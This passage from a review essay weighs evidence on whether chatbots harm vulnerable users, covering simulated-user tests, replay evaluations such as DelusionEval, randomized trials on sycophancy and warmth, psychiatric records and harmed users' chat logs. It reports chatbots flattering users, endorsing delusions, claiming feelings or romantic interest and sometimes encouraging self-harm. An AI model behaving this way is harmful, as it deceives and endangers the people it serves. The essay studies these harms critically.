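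In an exploratory comparison, messages that expressed grandiosity or were disorganized drew worse replies than those that expressed delusions. The result for disorganized messages fits the suggestion by Dohnány and colleagues that unusual language might lead a model to give undesirable replies. The study used only single messages. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, says in Dolan's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (2026) that the study may therefore underestimate the problem, because chatbots tend to perform worse in long conversations.

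### Scripts built from reported cases

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started from 18 reported cases of severe harm, including Alexander Taylor's. They had GPT-5 produce 2,160 scenarios by varying the person's age, gender, income and situation. In one, a 16-year-old girl becomes convinced that a company killed her chatbot companion in a software update. GPT-5 also wrote all the user's messages in advance, so that the person's condition worsened in stages that clinicians have described for addiction, anorexia, depression, psychosis, suicide and violence. Four models replied to these scripts, and a smaller version of GPT-5 judged whether each reply improved the situation, worsened it or made no difference.

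About 37% of the replies made things worse. The models handled depression and suicide best, and psychosis, addiction and plans for violence much less well. SIM-VAIL likewise found worse behavior toward users with psychosis than toward those with depression. The models again differed widely. On average across the six conditions, GPT-5 improved the situation in 87% of its replies, compared with 26% for Euryale, a modified version of Llama that people use for companionship and role-play.

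GPT-5 did better as the crisis deepened, with helpful replies rising from 76% at the earliest stage to 93% at the fourth, while Euryale's rate stayed at about 26% throughout. GPT-5's improvement does not necessarily contradict the escalation in SIM-VAIL, because the scripted users could not respond to what the chatbot said, so no feedback loop could form. Signs of danger were also easier for a model to recognize in the later messages. GPT-5's results may be somewhat inflated, since it was replying to messages it had written itself and a closely related model was the judge.

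If the pattern is real, exposure correlation can also run in the opposite direction. A person in open crisis may get more careful replies from GPT-5 than a person whose illness is just beginning. Vulnerable users whose condition is hard to recognize would then be the most exposed, including people like Torres, who had no diagnosis to mention.

### Real transcripts and newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real transcripts instead of invented users. The transcripts came from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while talking to chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The researchers selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages that showed the behaviors they wanted to study. At each user message, they gave a newer model the conversation up to that point and scored its reply. They then returned to the original transcript for the next message, so the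 new reply never influenced what the user said.

Every model therefore answered the same real messages, so differences in the scores reflect the models rather than the users. The table below shows results for some of the models, as a share of replies. Each column uses stretches of conversation that the researchers chose for that behavior.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
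|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the transcripts | 85% | 91% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 21% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 31% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 59% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 72% | 37% |

Even GPT-4o did much better than the original chatbots, although it had written most of the original replies. Part of the gap is a selection effect, because the researchers had picked stretches where the original chatbot behaved in these ways. The replays also lacked ChatGPT's memory feature and built-in instructions, so they may understate how badly a model behaves in the actual product. But they may overstate how badly GPT-5.4 behaves, because it had to continue conversations that another model had already led astray. On its own, GPT-5.4 might never have let them get that far.

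*DelusionEval* covers only vulnerable users, so it can't show whether they get worse replies than other users. It does show that long conversations make a chatbot behave worse. With up to 20 messages of history, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of its replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. With 350 more messages from the earlier conversation, it failed in 41%. Each additional 100 messages also raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and of relationship-seeking behavior by about 6, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. If lonely or manic users have longer conversations than others, they also get worse replies.

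In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same invented conversation with an increasingly delusional user. According to 404 Media, the conversation lasted 116 turns and centered on the belief that reality is a computer simulation, which Torres also believed. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave high-risk replies, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were safer.

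These tests suggest that developers can greatly reduce harmful replies to vulnerable users, and that some have. But progress has been uneven. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones. None of the tests described here includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, the generations in use at the end of 2026.

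## What do randomized experiments with people show?

Simulated users can't be harmed, so only studies of real people can show what a chatbot's behavior does to its users. In a randomized trial, participants are randomly assigned to different versions of a chatbot, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. If they differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the difference between the chatbots caused it. For ethical reasons, researchers give consenting adults short conversations and measure mild outcomes, such as stubbornness after a quarrel or sadness when the chats end.

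### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a real past quarrel where fault was debatable. One version of GPT-4o had hidden instructions to treat the person's conduct as justified, and the other had instructions to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". After eight rounds, participants who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who had talked to the critical version. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. In a second experiment, 804 people read about someone else's dispute and a single chatbot reply, and the effects were two to three times as large. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic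 version higher and were more inclined to use it again.

An effect of this size can't come only from a small vulnerable minority. In the first experiment, the group with the critical chatbot averaged about 4.2 out of 7, so a typical member could have moved up by at most 2.8 points. Even if everyone whom sycophancy affected had moved to 7, it must have affected roughly a third of participants or more to raise the average by a full point. Most of those people are very unlikely to have had a serious mental illness. However, feeling surer of yourself after a quarrel is far less serious than having a delusion.

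Chatbots can also strengthen beliefs in which people have no personal stake. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them while a chatbot supplied further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is that they go up by two. Of the people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples of it. Confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 in the first group and fell by 57 points in the second, as the random examples contradicted people's guesses.

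The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one told to choose examples that fit the user's guess, such as 8, 10, 12. These examples are valid, so the result resembles that of Chandra and colleagues' simulation, where a bot misled users by choosing which true facts to report.

### Compared with what?

Each of these effects is a difference between two chatbots, so it depends as much on the comparison chatbot as on the one being tested. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin objects that the comparison chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment was instructed to condemn the user. In real life, someone might discuss a quarrel with a spouse or friend instead of a chatbot, and that person could take their side even more readily. The same chatbot can therefore look harmful or helpful depending on what it replaces. Tappin cites an experiment in which 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced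 loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it.

An experiment on economic decisions supports his point. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to discuss the decision with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, or to decide without a chat.

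The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Chatting with it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected it to push such people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people allow for the sycophancy and still pick up useful information. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect but did not reverse it. So the more sycophantic chatbot looks harmful compared with the ordinary one, but not compared with no chat.

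The reply to Tappin is that developers choose between versions of a chatbot, so the right comparison for that choice is another version. Tappin grants that Cheng and colleagues' experiment is well designed to measure the effect of more versus less sycophantic AI. The same comparison is right for testing whether model behavior and user vulnerability add up or interact, because that question is about how the chatbot behaves, not whether people should use one.

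This reply is stronger when the second chatbot is one that a developer might release. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice.

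These effects are small. Compared with the neutral version, sycophancy did not significantly change how much time people spent with others, how well they felt understood by them, or how humble they were about their own opinions. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the critical chatbot.

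The choice of comparison also affects tests of the interactive model. Harsh criticism might hurt depressed people more than others. A trial comparing a flattering chatbot with a critical one would then find a larger difference among depressed participants, which researchers could mistake for extra sensitivity to flattery. Users also differ in what a chatbot replaces. An evening with a flattering chatbot may replace an honest conversation for someone with close friends, but hours of brooding for someone who is isolated. The isolated person could then lose less by using it, even if both respond to its words in the same way.

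### A month with a friendlier chatbot

In the largest trial, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested relationship-seeking behavior, and they report the results in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes a language model's replies friendlier when added to its internal activity and colder when subtracted. They applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 in graded amounts to make five versions, from cold and formal to intensely warm. In tests, the model kept its assigned style even when a simulated user asked it to change, while models given written instructions often did not. The warmer versions were also more sycophantic, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of the two behaviors.

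Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions and asked them to talk to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later, for a total of 3,534 participants.

In the four-week trial, users of the warm versions became more attached than users of the cold ones. On 100-point scales, they scored about 10 points higher on feeling understood, 6 points higher on sadness when the week's conversations ended, and 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. Their belief that AI is really conscious was also 5 points stronger. Attachment was highest with the moderately warm version, and by the researchers' measure the typical chatbot released in 2025 was almost as warm. Users at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth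 session the difference had fallen to 4 points.

Mental health did not change on average. Emotional health, a combined score based mainly on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, differed by 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people, did not differ significantly either.

The researchers also looked for a pattern they call dependency, in which a person likes the chatbot less as the weeks pass but is increasingly sad to stop. This pattern is much milder than clinical addiction, because even slight changes in the two ratings count. About 23% of participants showed it. The warm versions raised the share by roughly four percentage points, or one extra person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. At the end of the trial, participants could finish at once or stay to say goodbye to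 the chatbot. Overall, users of the warm versions did not say goodbye significantly more often than users of the cold ones.

The trial also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional topics or politics. Emotional topics, like warmth, added one case of dependency for every 23 people, and the two together added one for every 11. Kirk and colleagues write that the effect "strengthens considerably" in the combination, but two additive effects would give about the same figure, since one in 23 plus one in 23 is about one in 11.5. The sum would come out this way even if there were an interaction, because in a trial with equal groups each average effect already includes half of it.

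A smaller trial of a commercial companion app found even weaker effects. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. At the end, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they perceived on their relationships. Four weeks later, 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing after the trial, while 22% of the Replika group said they had kept chatting.

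### Why the findings on heavy use are weaker evidence

Participants in these trials spent only minutes a day with a chatbot, so the results can't show what heavy use does. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI looked at differences in the amount of use. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

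The assigned conditions made little difference. For example, users of the engaging voice ended up 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than text users, on a five-point scale. Comparing them with users of the neutral voice is a better test of emotional style, because both groups talked aloud. Neutral-voice users ended up 0.07 points below text users, so the two voice groups differed by only about 0.04 points.

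The amount of use was more closely related to how people fared. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and they socialized less with other people. But the time people spent was not randomized. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day by choice, and people who choose to talk longer may differ from the rest. For example, a participant whose partner moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't remove the effect of a later event. Heavy use may well do some harm, but on this point the trial's evidence is no stronger than that of a survey that questions the same people twice.

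Even the estimates for the assigned conditions are less reliable than they look, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so comparing people who talked equally long means comparing typical users of the voice with unusually keen users of text. If the voice does harm by keeping people talking, the adjustment also removes that harm from the estimate.

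### Were vulnerable people affected more?

Any of these trials could have tested whether vulnerability was a moderator, meaning a trait that changes the size of an effect. This requires an interaction term, which allows the chatbot's effect to vary with the trait. Including the trait only as a covariate adjusts for overall differences in scores between people with and without it. Suppose a warm chatbot raises distress by four points in the quarter of participants who are depressed and has no effect on the rest. An analysis with depression only as a covariate would report an effect of one point for everyone.

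| Trial | User traits tested as moderators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personality, demographics, attitudes to AI, AI use | Average effect of sycophancy barely changed |
| Batista and Griffiths | None reported | No test |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Frequency of AI use | Opposite leanings converged less among infrequent users |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Social ties, agreeableness, trust in AI | No moderation of the main outcomes |
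| Kirk and colleagues | None in the main analyses, where starting mental health was a covariate | No test |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Combined measure of loneliness and distress | No significant difference within the Replika group |
| Fang and colleagues | Early socializing, dependence and problematic use | Several interactions, mostly small and in different directions |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy, not just vulnerable people. Part of their evidence is that its average effect hardly changed when they added interaction terms. But an average can stay the same even when the effect differs greatly between people, as in the example of the depressed quarter. They also report that no trait significantly moderated how people rated the chatbot, but rating a chatbot highly is different from being swayed by it. Their personality questionnaire covers neuroticism,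 a tendency toward anxiety and low mood, but they did not select or group participants by mental health. Participants answered the questions about themselves after the chat, which may have influenced some answers, such as those about attitudes to AI.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested a more relevant trait, the strength of people's social ties. In an analysis planned in advance, they found no sign that sycophancy affected people with weaker ties more. In the three-week trial, however, three of the four main outcomes showed no significant average effect of sycophancy compared with the neutral chatbot, so there was little effect for social ties to moderate. The analysis did not cover the drop in social satisfaction, which was an exploratory outcome.

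Guingrich and Graziano addressed the question most directly. They divided the Replika users into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism. The two groups reported about the same impact on their social lives (p = 0.40). With groups this small, the study had a good chance of detecting only a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. The measure also counted helpful and harmful impacts alike, so it would have missed Replika helping one group and hurting the other. The researchers compared more and less vulnerable people separately among Replika users and word-game players, but did not test whether the gap differed between users and players.

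Another result from the Replika trial suggests that needier users may benefit more. Participants who wanted company more at the start saw Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported better effects on their relationships. This would fit differential susceptibility, but people who enjoy a chatbot may also give it higher ratings on everything.

Fang and colleagues found interactions, but they are hard to interpret. Participants who were more dependent early on ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. Those with more problematic use early on did worse when assigned impersonal topics. But the researchers took these "initial" measurements after a week of chatting, when the assigned version could already have affected them. Early dependence also averaged only 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so most participants had almost no room to improve. The researchers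 also found that people with a stronger tendency toward attachment became lonelier. Without a group that used no chatbot, we can't tell whether ChatGPT affected these people more or whether they would have become lonelier anyway.

The only difference between users that Conlon and Schwardmann report is that people who used AI less than weekly were drawn less toward the other side, perhaps because they made less allowance for the chatbot's flattery. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, simulated users who knew that the bot might be sycophantic were also safer. Inexperience with chatbots may therefore be a vulnerability that psychiatric questionnaires would not detect.

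None of these trials recruited people because they were at risk of psychosis. Tappin describes one in which every participant had clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more among those who used Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for therapy, than among those on a waiting list. Vulnerable people can evidently do well with a carefully designed chatbot, although being on a waiting list may itself make symptoms worse. The trial didn't test a sycophantic chatbot, so it can't show how the same people would respond to one.

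### Why a missing difference proves little

A trial may find no moderation because the effects are equal for vulnerable and other users, or because it included too few vulnerable people to detect a difference. If one person in 50 is prone to psychosis, a trial with 800 participants and two chatbots will include about eight such people per chatbot. Even the precise null result for emotional health in Kirk and colleagues' trial is compatible with serious harm to a few users. If the warm versions lowered emotional health by one standard deviation in 5% of users and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations, which is within the confidence interval.

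The doses were also small. Twenty-one conversations of 5 to 10 minutes total at most three and a half hours in a month, much less than Eugene Torres spent on some days. People who are becoming manic or psychotic are also probably less likely to join an online study and complete weeks of questionnaires.

Better trials might still find that a chatbot changes everyone's beliefs or mood by the same amount. This would support additivity for ratings of belief or mood, but not necessarily for the risk of psychosis. In the threshold model, equal effects on a mild outcome can occur alongside very unequal risks of a severe one.

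## What can clinical records, surveys, chat logs and incident reports show?

Hospital records, chat logs and case reports include instances of severe harm, which the trials do not. But the people in them weren't randomly assigned to a chatbot, and most of these sources cover only some of the four groups in the table of risks. For example, a study of psychiatric patients leaves out users without a vulnerability, and a collection of harmed users leaves out everyone who stayed well.

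### Hospital records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center noticed more patients with delusions involving AI. To see how common such delusions were, Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the hospital's records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT" and kept the patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis (*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*). Three raters read the notes and sorted the 73 remaining patients into three groups.

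| Patients with psychosis whose notes mention AI | Number | In their first episode |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Neutral chatbot use | 17 | 18% |
| Delusions about AI, no documented chatbot use | 28 | 29% |

According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the hospital gave mental health care to 215,712 people in that period. The 28 patients with AI psychosis are 0.013% of them, or about 1 in 7,700. This is not the risk of using a chatbot, because the 215,712 include people who never used one, and the 28 exclude anyone whose clinician didn't ask about chatbots or didn't record the answer.

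The comparison with neutral users is more informative, because both groups had psychosis and used chatbots. Three of the neutral users (18%) were in a first episode, according to a Korean summary of the study, Lee (2026), *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*. The odds of being in a first episode were therefore about seven times as high among the harmed patients, but the groups were so small that the confidence interval runs from roughly 1.7 to 31. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If she is right, the most dangerous vulnerability may be early psychosis that no doctor has yet diagnosed.

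The difference could also come from what clinicians record. When someone becomes psychotic for the first time, clinicians look for a cause and may ask about chatbots in detail. When they have treated a patient for ten years, they may attribute the same kind of conversations to the illness.

### What "amplifier" means

The raters also judged what part the chatbot had played, using four roles that the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous and two colleagues had proposed. In Harvard's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, Torous explains these roles.

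| Role | What the chatbot does | Vanderbilt patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness | 3 |
| Amplifier | Makes existing symptoms worse | 18 |
| Co-author | Encourages risky actions through a story that develops over time | 1 |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | 6 |

(The figure for co-author is what the other three leave over.)

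Three of these roles have implications for the four risks. If the chatbot is only the object of a delusion, better model behavior would not have prevented the illness. Torous gives the example of a person developing schizophrenia who decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers. Without the chatbot, that person would probably still develop schizophrenia. A catalyst adds risk for people who would otherwise have stayed well, and an amplifier makes things worse for people already vulnerable. The co-author role concerns what the person does, not how the illness began. Torous's example is a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his belief that he was an assassin.

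To assign the chatbot a role, a rater has to guess what would have happened without it, and a medical note can't show whether that guess is right. Torous considers the catalyst role very hard to prove. Psychiatric News notes that the Vanderbilt rating system also lacks clinical validation.

Raters can also define "catalyst" and "amplifier" differently. Torous reserves "amplifier" for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first episode and 18 were rated as amplifier cases, so at least seven were both. The raters evidently counted early or milder symptoms as existing ones. Under Torous's stricter definition, some of these patients might have been catalyst cases.

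The amplifier rating given to 64% of cases does not by itself support the interactive model. In these cases a vulnerable patient used a chatbot and got worse, but psychosis often worsens by itself in its early stages, so some of these patients might have deteriorated just as much without a chatbot. Even where the chatbot did contribute, the rating describes the patient's condition beforehand, not the size of the chatbot's effect. Suppose a chatbot adds two points to everyone's symptoms on a ten-point scale, and people see a doctor when they reach seven. Someone who starts at six will be recorded as an amplifier case, while someone who starts at one will never appear in the records, even though the chatbot affected both equally.

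The share of cases that involve vulnerable people also depends on how many users are vulnerable. In the invented table of risks, users whose chatbot behaves harmfully have a risk of 60 per 100,000 if they are vulnerable and 6 per 100,000 if they are not. If everyone's chatbot behaved harmfully and 15% of users were vulnerable, vulnerable people would make up 64% of cases. In the additive version of the table, where vulnerable users have a risk of 24 per 100,000 instead of 60, they would make up the same 64% if 31% of users were vulnerable. The hospital researchers selected patients with psychosis, so a high share of people with earlier symptoms would be expected whether vulnerability and chatbot behavior add up or interact.

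### What else changed after GPT-4o

Of the 28 patients, 24 came to the hospital's attention after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues point to that model's sycophancy. If they are right, the timing is evidence that model behavior matters, but several other things also changed.

The months after the release make up 57% of the study period, so 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen there if cases had arrived at a steady rate. ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly, reaching 100 million within two months of its launch in November 2022 and more than 700 million a week two and a half years later, according to Rossillo's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’*. If average chatbot use was four times as high after the release as before it, 23 or 24 of the cases would have come after it even if no chatbot's behavior had changed. Press reports about AI psychosis in 2025 probably also made clinicians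 more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answer.

The link to GPT-4o itself is also weak. The search term "ChatGPT" matched in only 54% of the AI psychosis cases, so many of the other patients may have used something else. OpenAI released the update it later withdrew for excessive flattery almost a year after GPT-4o came out, and GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's main model well before the study ended. A release can serve as a natural experiment only if researchers know who was using which model.

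### The Danish records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who described the student with mania, and two colleagues searched the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. The notes of 126 patients mentioned chatbots or ChatGPT. The researchers judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of them. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed good for them, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

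The 11 patients with delusions are 0.02% of the total, close to the 0.013% at Vanderbilt. Both studies relied on clinicians who had not been told to ask about chatbots, so the agreement is limited evidence that the rates are accurate. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that entries about potentially harmful use became more frequent over time. As at Vanderbilt, growing chatbot use and attention to it could account for much of the increase.

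Østergaard thinks doctors now know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is a sensible warning for clinics to give, but everyone in the Danish study was a psychiatric patient, so the study can't show whether chatbots add more risk for patients than for other people. It also can't show whether harm outweighs benefit among patients, because doctors are more likely to record that a chatbot reinforced a delusion than that it kept someone company.

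### A survey of young adults

Clinical records miss people who never see a psychiatrist, but surveys can reach them. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) analyzed 952 responses to their July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25. In this sample, 28% met the cutoff for elevated psychosis risk on a screening questionnaire that asks about unusual experiences and how distressing they are. A high score means only that a clinical assessment is more likely to find a real risk, and most of these people will never become psychotic.

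The two risk groups did not differ in whether they had ever used generative AI, but among those who had, 22% of people at elevated risk used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the others (odds ratio 2.56, confidence interval 1.71 to 3.83). People at elevated risk also started more conversations a day, though their sessions were not significantly longer. Higher risk scores were more strongly associated with using chatbots for emotional support than with using them for tasks or learning, and people at elevated risk more often saw a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner.

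This association could arise in several ways.

- Risk could lead to use. Someone who is lonely, or puzzled by strange experiences, may turn to a chatbot because it is always available and doesn't judge.
- Use could raise risk, for example if late-night conversations cost people sleep or if the chatbot validates odd ideas.
- Something else could cause both. A student who has dropped out and sleeps badly may have more unusual experiences and also more hours to fill.

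Buck and Maheux questioned each person only once, so their data can't separate these explanations. They also didn't measure what the chatbots said, so the survey tests neither the additive nor the interactive model. If risk does lead to use, the survey is evidence of exposure correlation and gives a rough idea of its size. If only people who use chatbots several times a day could come to harm, and all of them were equally likely to, harm would be 2.2 times as common in the elevated-risk group, because 22% rather than 10% of its members use chatbots that much. A much larger gap, like the tenfold one in the invented table, would need a further explanation, such as worse replies, greater sensitivity or a much larger difference in total hours.

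The survey also covered delusion-like experiences with AI, such as paranoid thoughts about it or conversations that reinforced a grandiose belief. Between 13.3% and 30.7% of people at elevated risk reported them, depending on the item. The link with psychosis risk is partly due to overlap between the two questionnaires, which both include questions about unusual beliefs.

Chatbot use and psychosis are also likely to coincide by chance, because so many young people use chatbots. University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research organization RAND showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis most often begins at those ages. Even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, about a fifth of the people who fall ill at that age would have been asking one for such advice, and many of them would have chat logs that appear to show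 the chatbot contributed.

### Logs from ordinary users

Chat logs record what the chatbot said. Sharma and colleagues also used their classifier to check 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the user was vulnerable. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", meaning that it could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

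This looks like exposure correlation, but there are two other possible explanations. People in distress probably talk more about relationships and health, which are riskier topics. The same classifier also judged both whether users were vulnerable and whether their beliefs were being distorted, using the same text. If a user writes that his neighbors are spying on him and the chatbot agrees, the classifier can count the exchange as evidence of both.

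Another result comes closer to testing sensitivity. Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, users who seemed more vulnerable more often showed signs of having actually been affected, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. Since all of these conversations had passed the same threshold, this suggests that vulnerable users may take more harm from comparable replies, as a strong form of the interactive model would predict. The evidence is weak, however, because vulnerable users may have had more of the severe conversations within that group, and people who confide more about their troubles probably also report more of the consequences. The signs of harm were also most strongly associated with treating Claude as an authority and with attachment to it, both of which can develop during the conversations themselves.

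Anthropic's figure of 1 in 300 is hard to compare with OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its users show signs of severe distress, because Anthropic counted conversations rather than people, and one person in crisis may have many conversations. Anthropic's category also covers more than psychiatric emergencies and can include domestic abuse or the loss of a home. Neither figure measures how many people felt better afterward.

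Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Signs of user vulnerability also increased. The new models may have behaved worse, more vulnerable people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more willing to confide. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the same problem applies to the Vanderbilt cases after GPT-4o.

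### Companion chats with a separate measure of risk

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, combined questionnaire scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness to divide users into higher and lower psychological risk, so they did not have to judge vulnerability from the conversation alone. Their 47,000 messages came from 110 people who talked weekly to GPT-4.1 for four weeks in a controlled study, and from users who donated their chats with Replika and Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters.

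A language model sorted each user message into one of five types, such as distress about an outside event, inner distress or a request for help. It also sorted each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement with a belief. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message. They compared replies to the same type of message, so their results don't only reflect vulnerable users writing more about their distress.

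GPT-4.1 and Replika both responded differently to higher-risk users than to lower-risk ones. When users described distress about an outside event, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask higher-risk users a follow-up question. When users described inner distress, Replika was 26 points more likely to ask higher-risk users a question and 13 points less likely to agree with their beliefs. Character.AI's responses to the two groups did not differ significantly for either kind of distress.

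If these differences are real, exposure correlation depends on the product, and some chatbots may treat vulnerable users more carefully. But the groups were small, and Chu and colleagues treat the comparisons as exploratory. Only five of the hundreds they ran passed their strictest statistical test, and all five concerned what people talked about, not how much psychological risk they had.

GPT-4.1's responses also changed over the four weeks. When users expressed inner distress, the probability that it asked a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week, while it more often set limits or referred them elsewhere. It rarely challenged them more than before. The researchers consider the drop in questions a problem because questions can help a person think through a difficulty rather than dwell on it. This is plausible, but the study did not measure whether anyone got better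 or worse, and some of these people might have needed a referral to a human counselor.

### Logs from people who were harmed

The best evidence on severe harm comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). It draws on the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, one of whom died by suicide. Some were recruited through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people who say that AI has harmed them emotionally. Mehta and colleagues used the same logs to study how users and chatbots influenced each other.

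A language model labeled the messages, and people checked a sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy, and 37.5% described the user or his ideas as having great significance. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it too and to claim feelings or consciousness. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the chatbot may have been more likely to fall in love.

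In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The harmful replies would be dangerous for anyone in that state, but most users of the same model never send such a message and so are never exposed to this failure.

Without logs from people who used the same chatbots just as heavily and stayed well, we can't tell which of these behaviors set the harmful conversations apart. Some of the labels also cover ordinary conduct. For example, 36% of the chatbots' messages summarized what the user had said, which counts as sycophancy in this study, although good listeners do it too.

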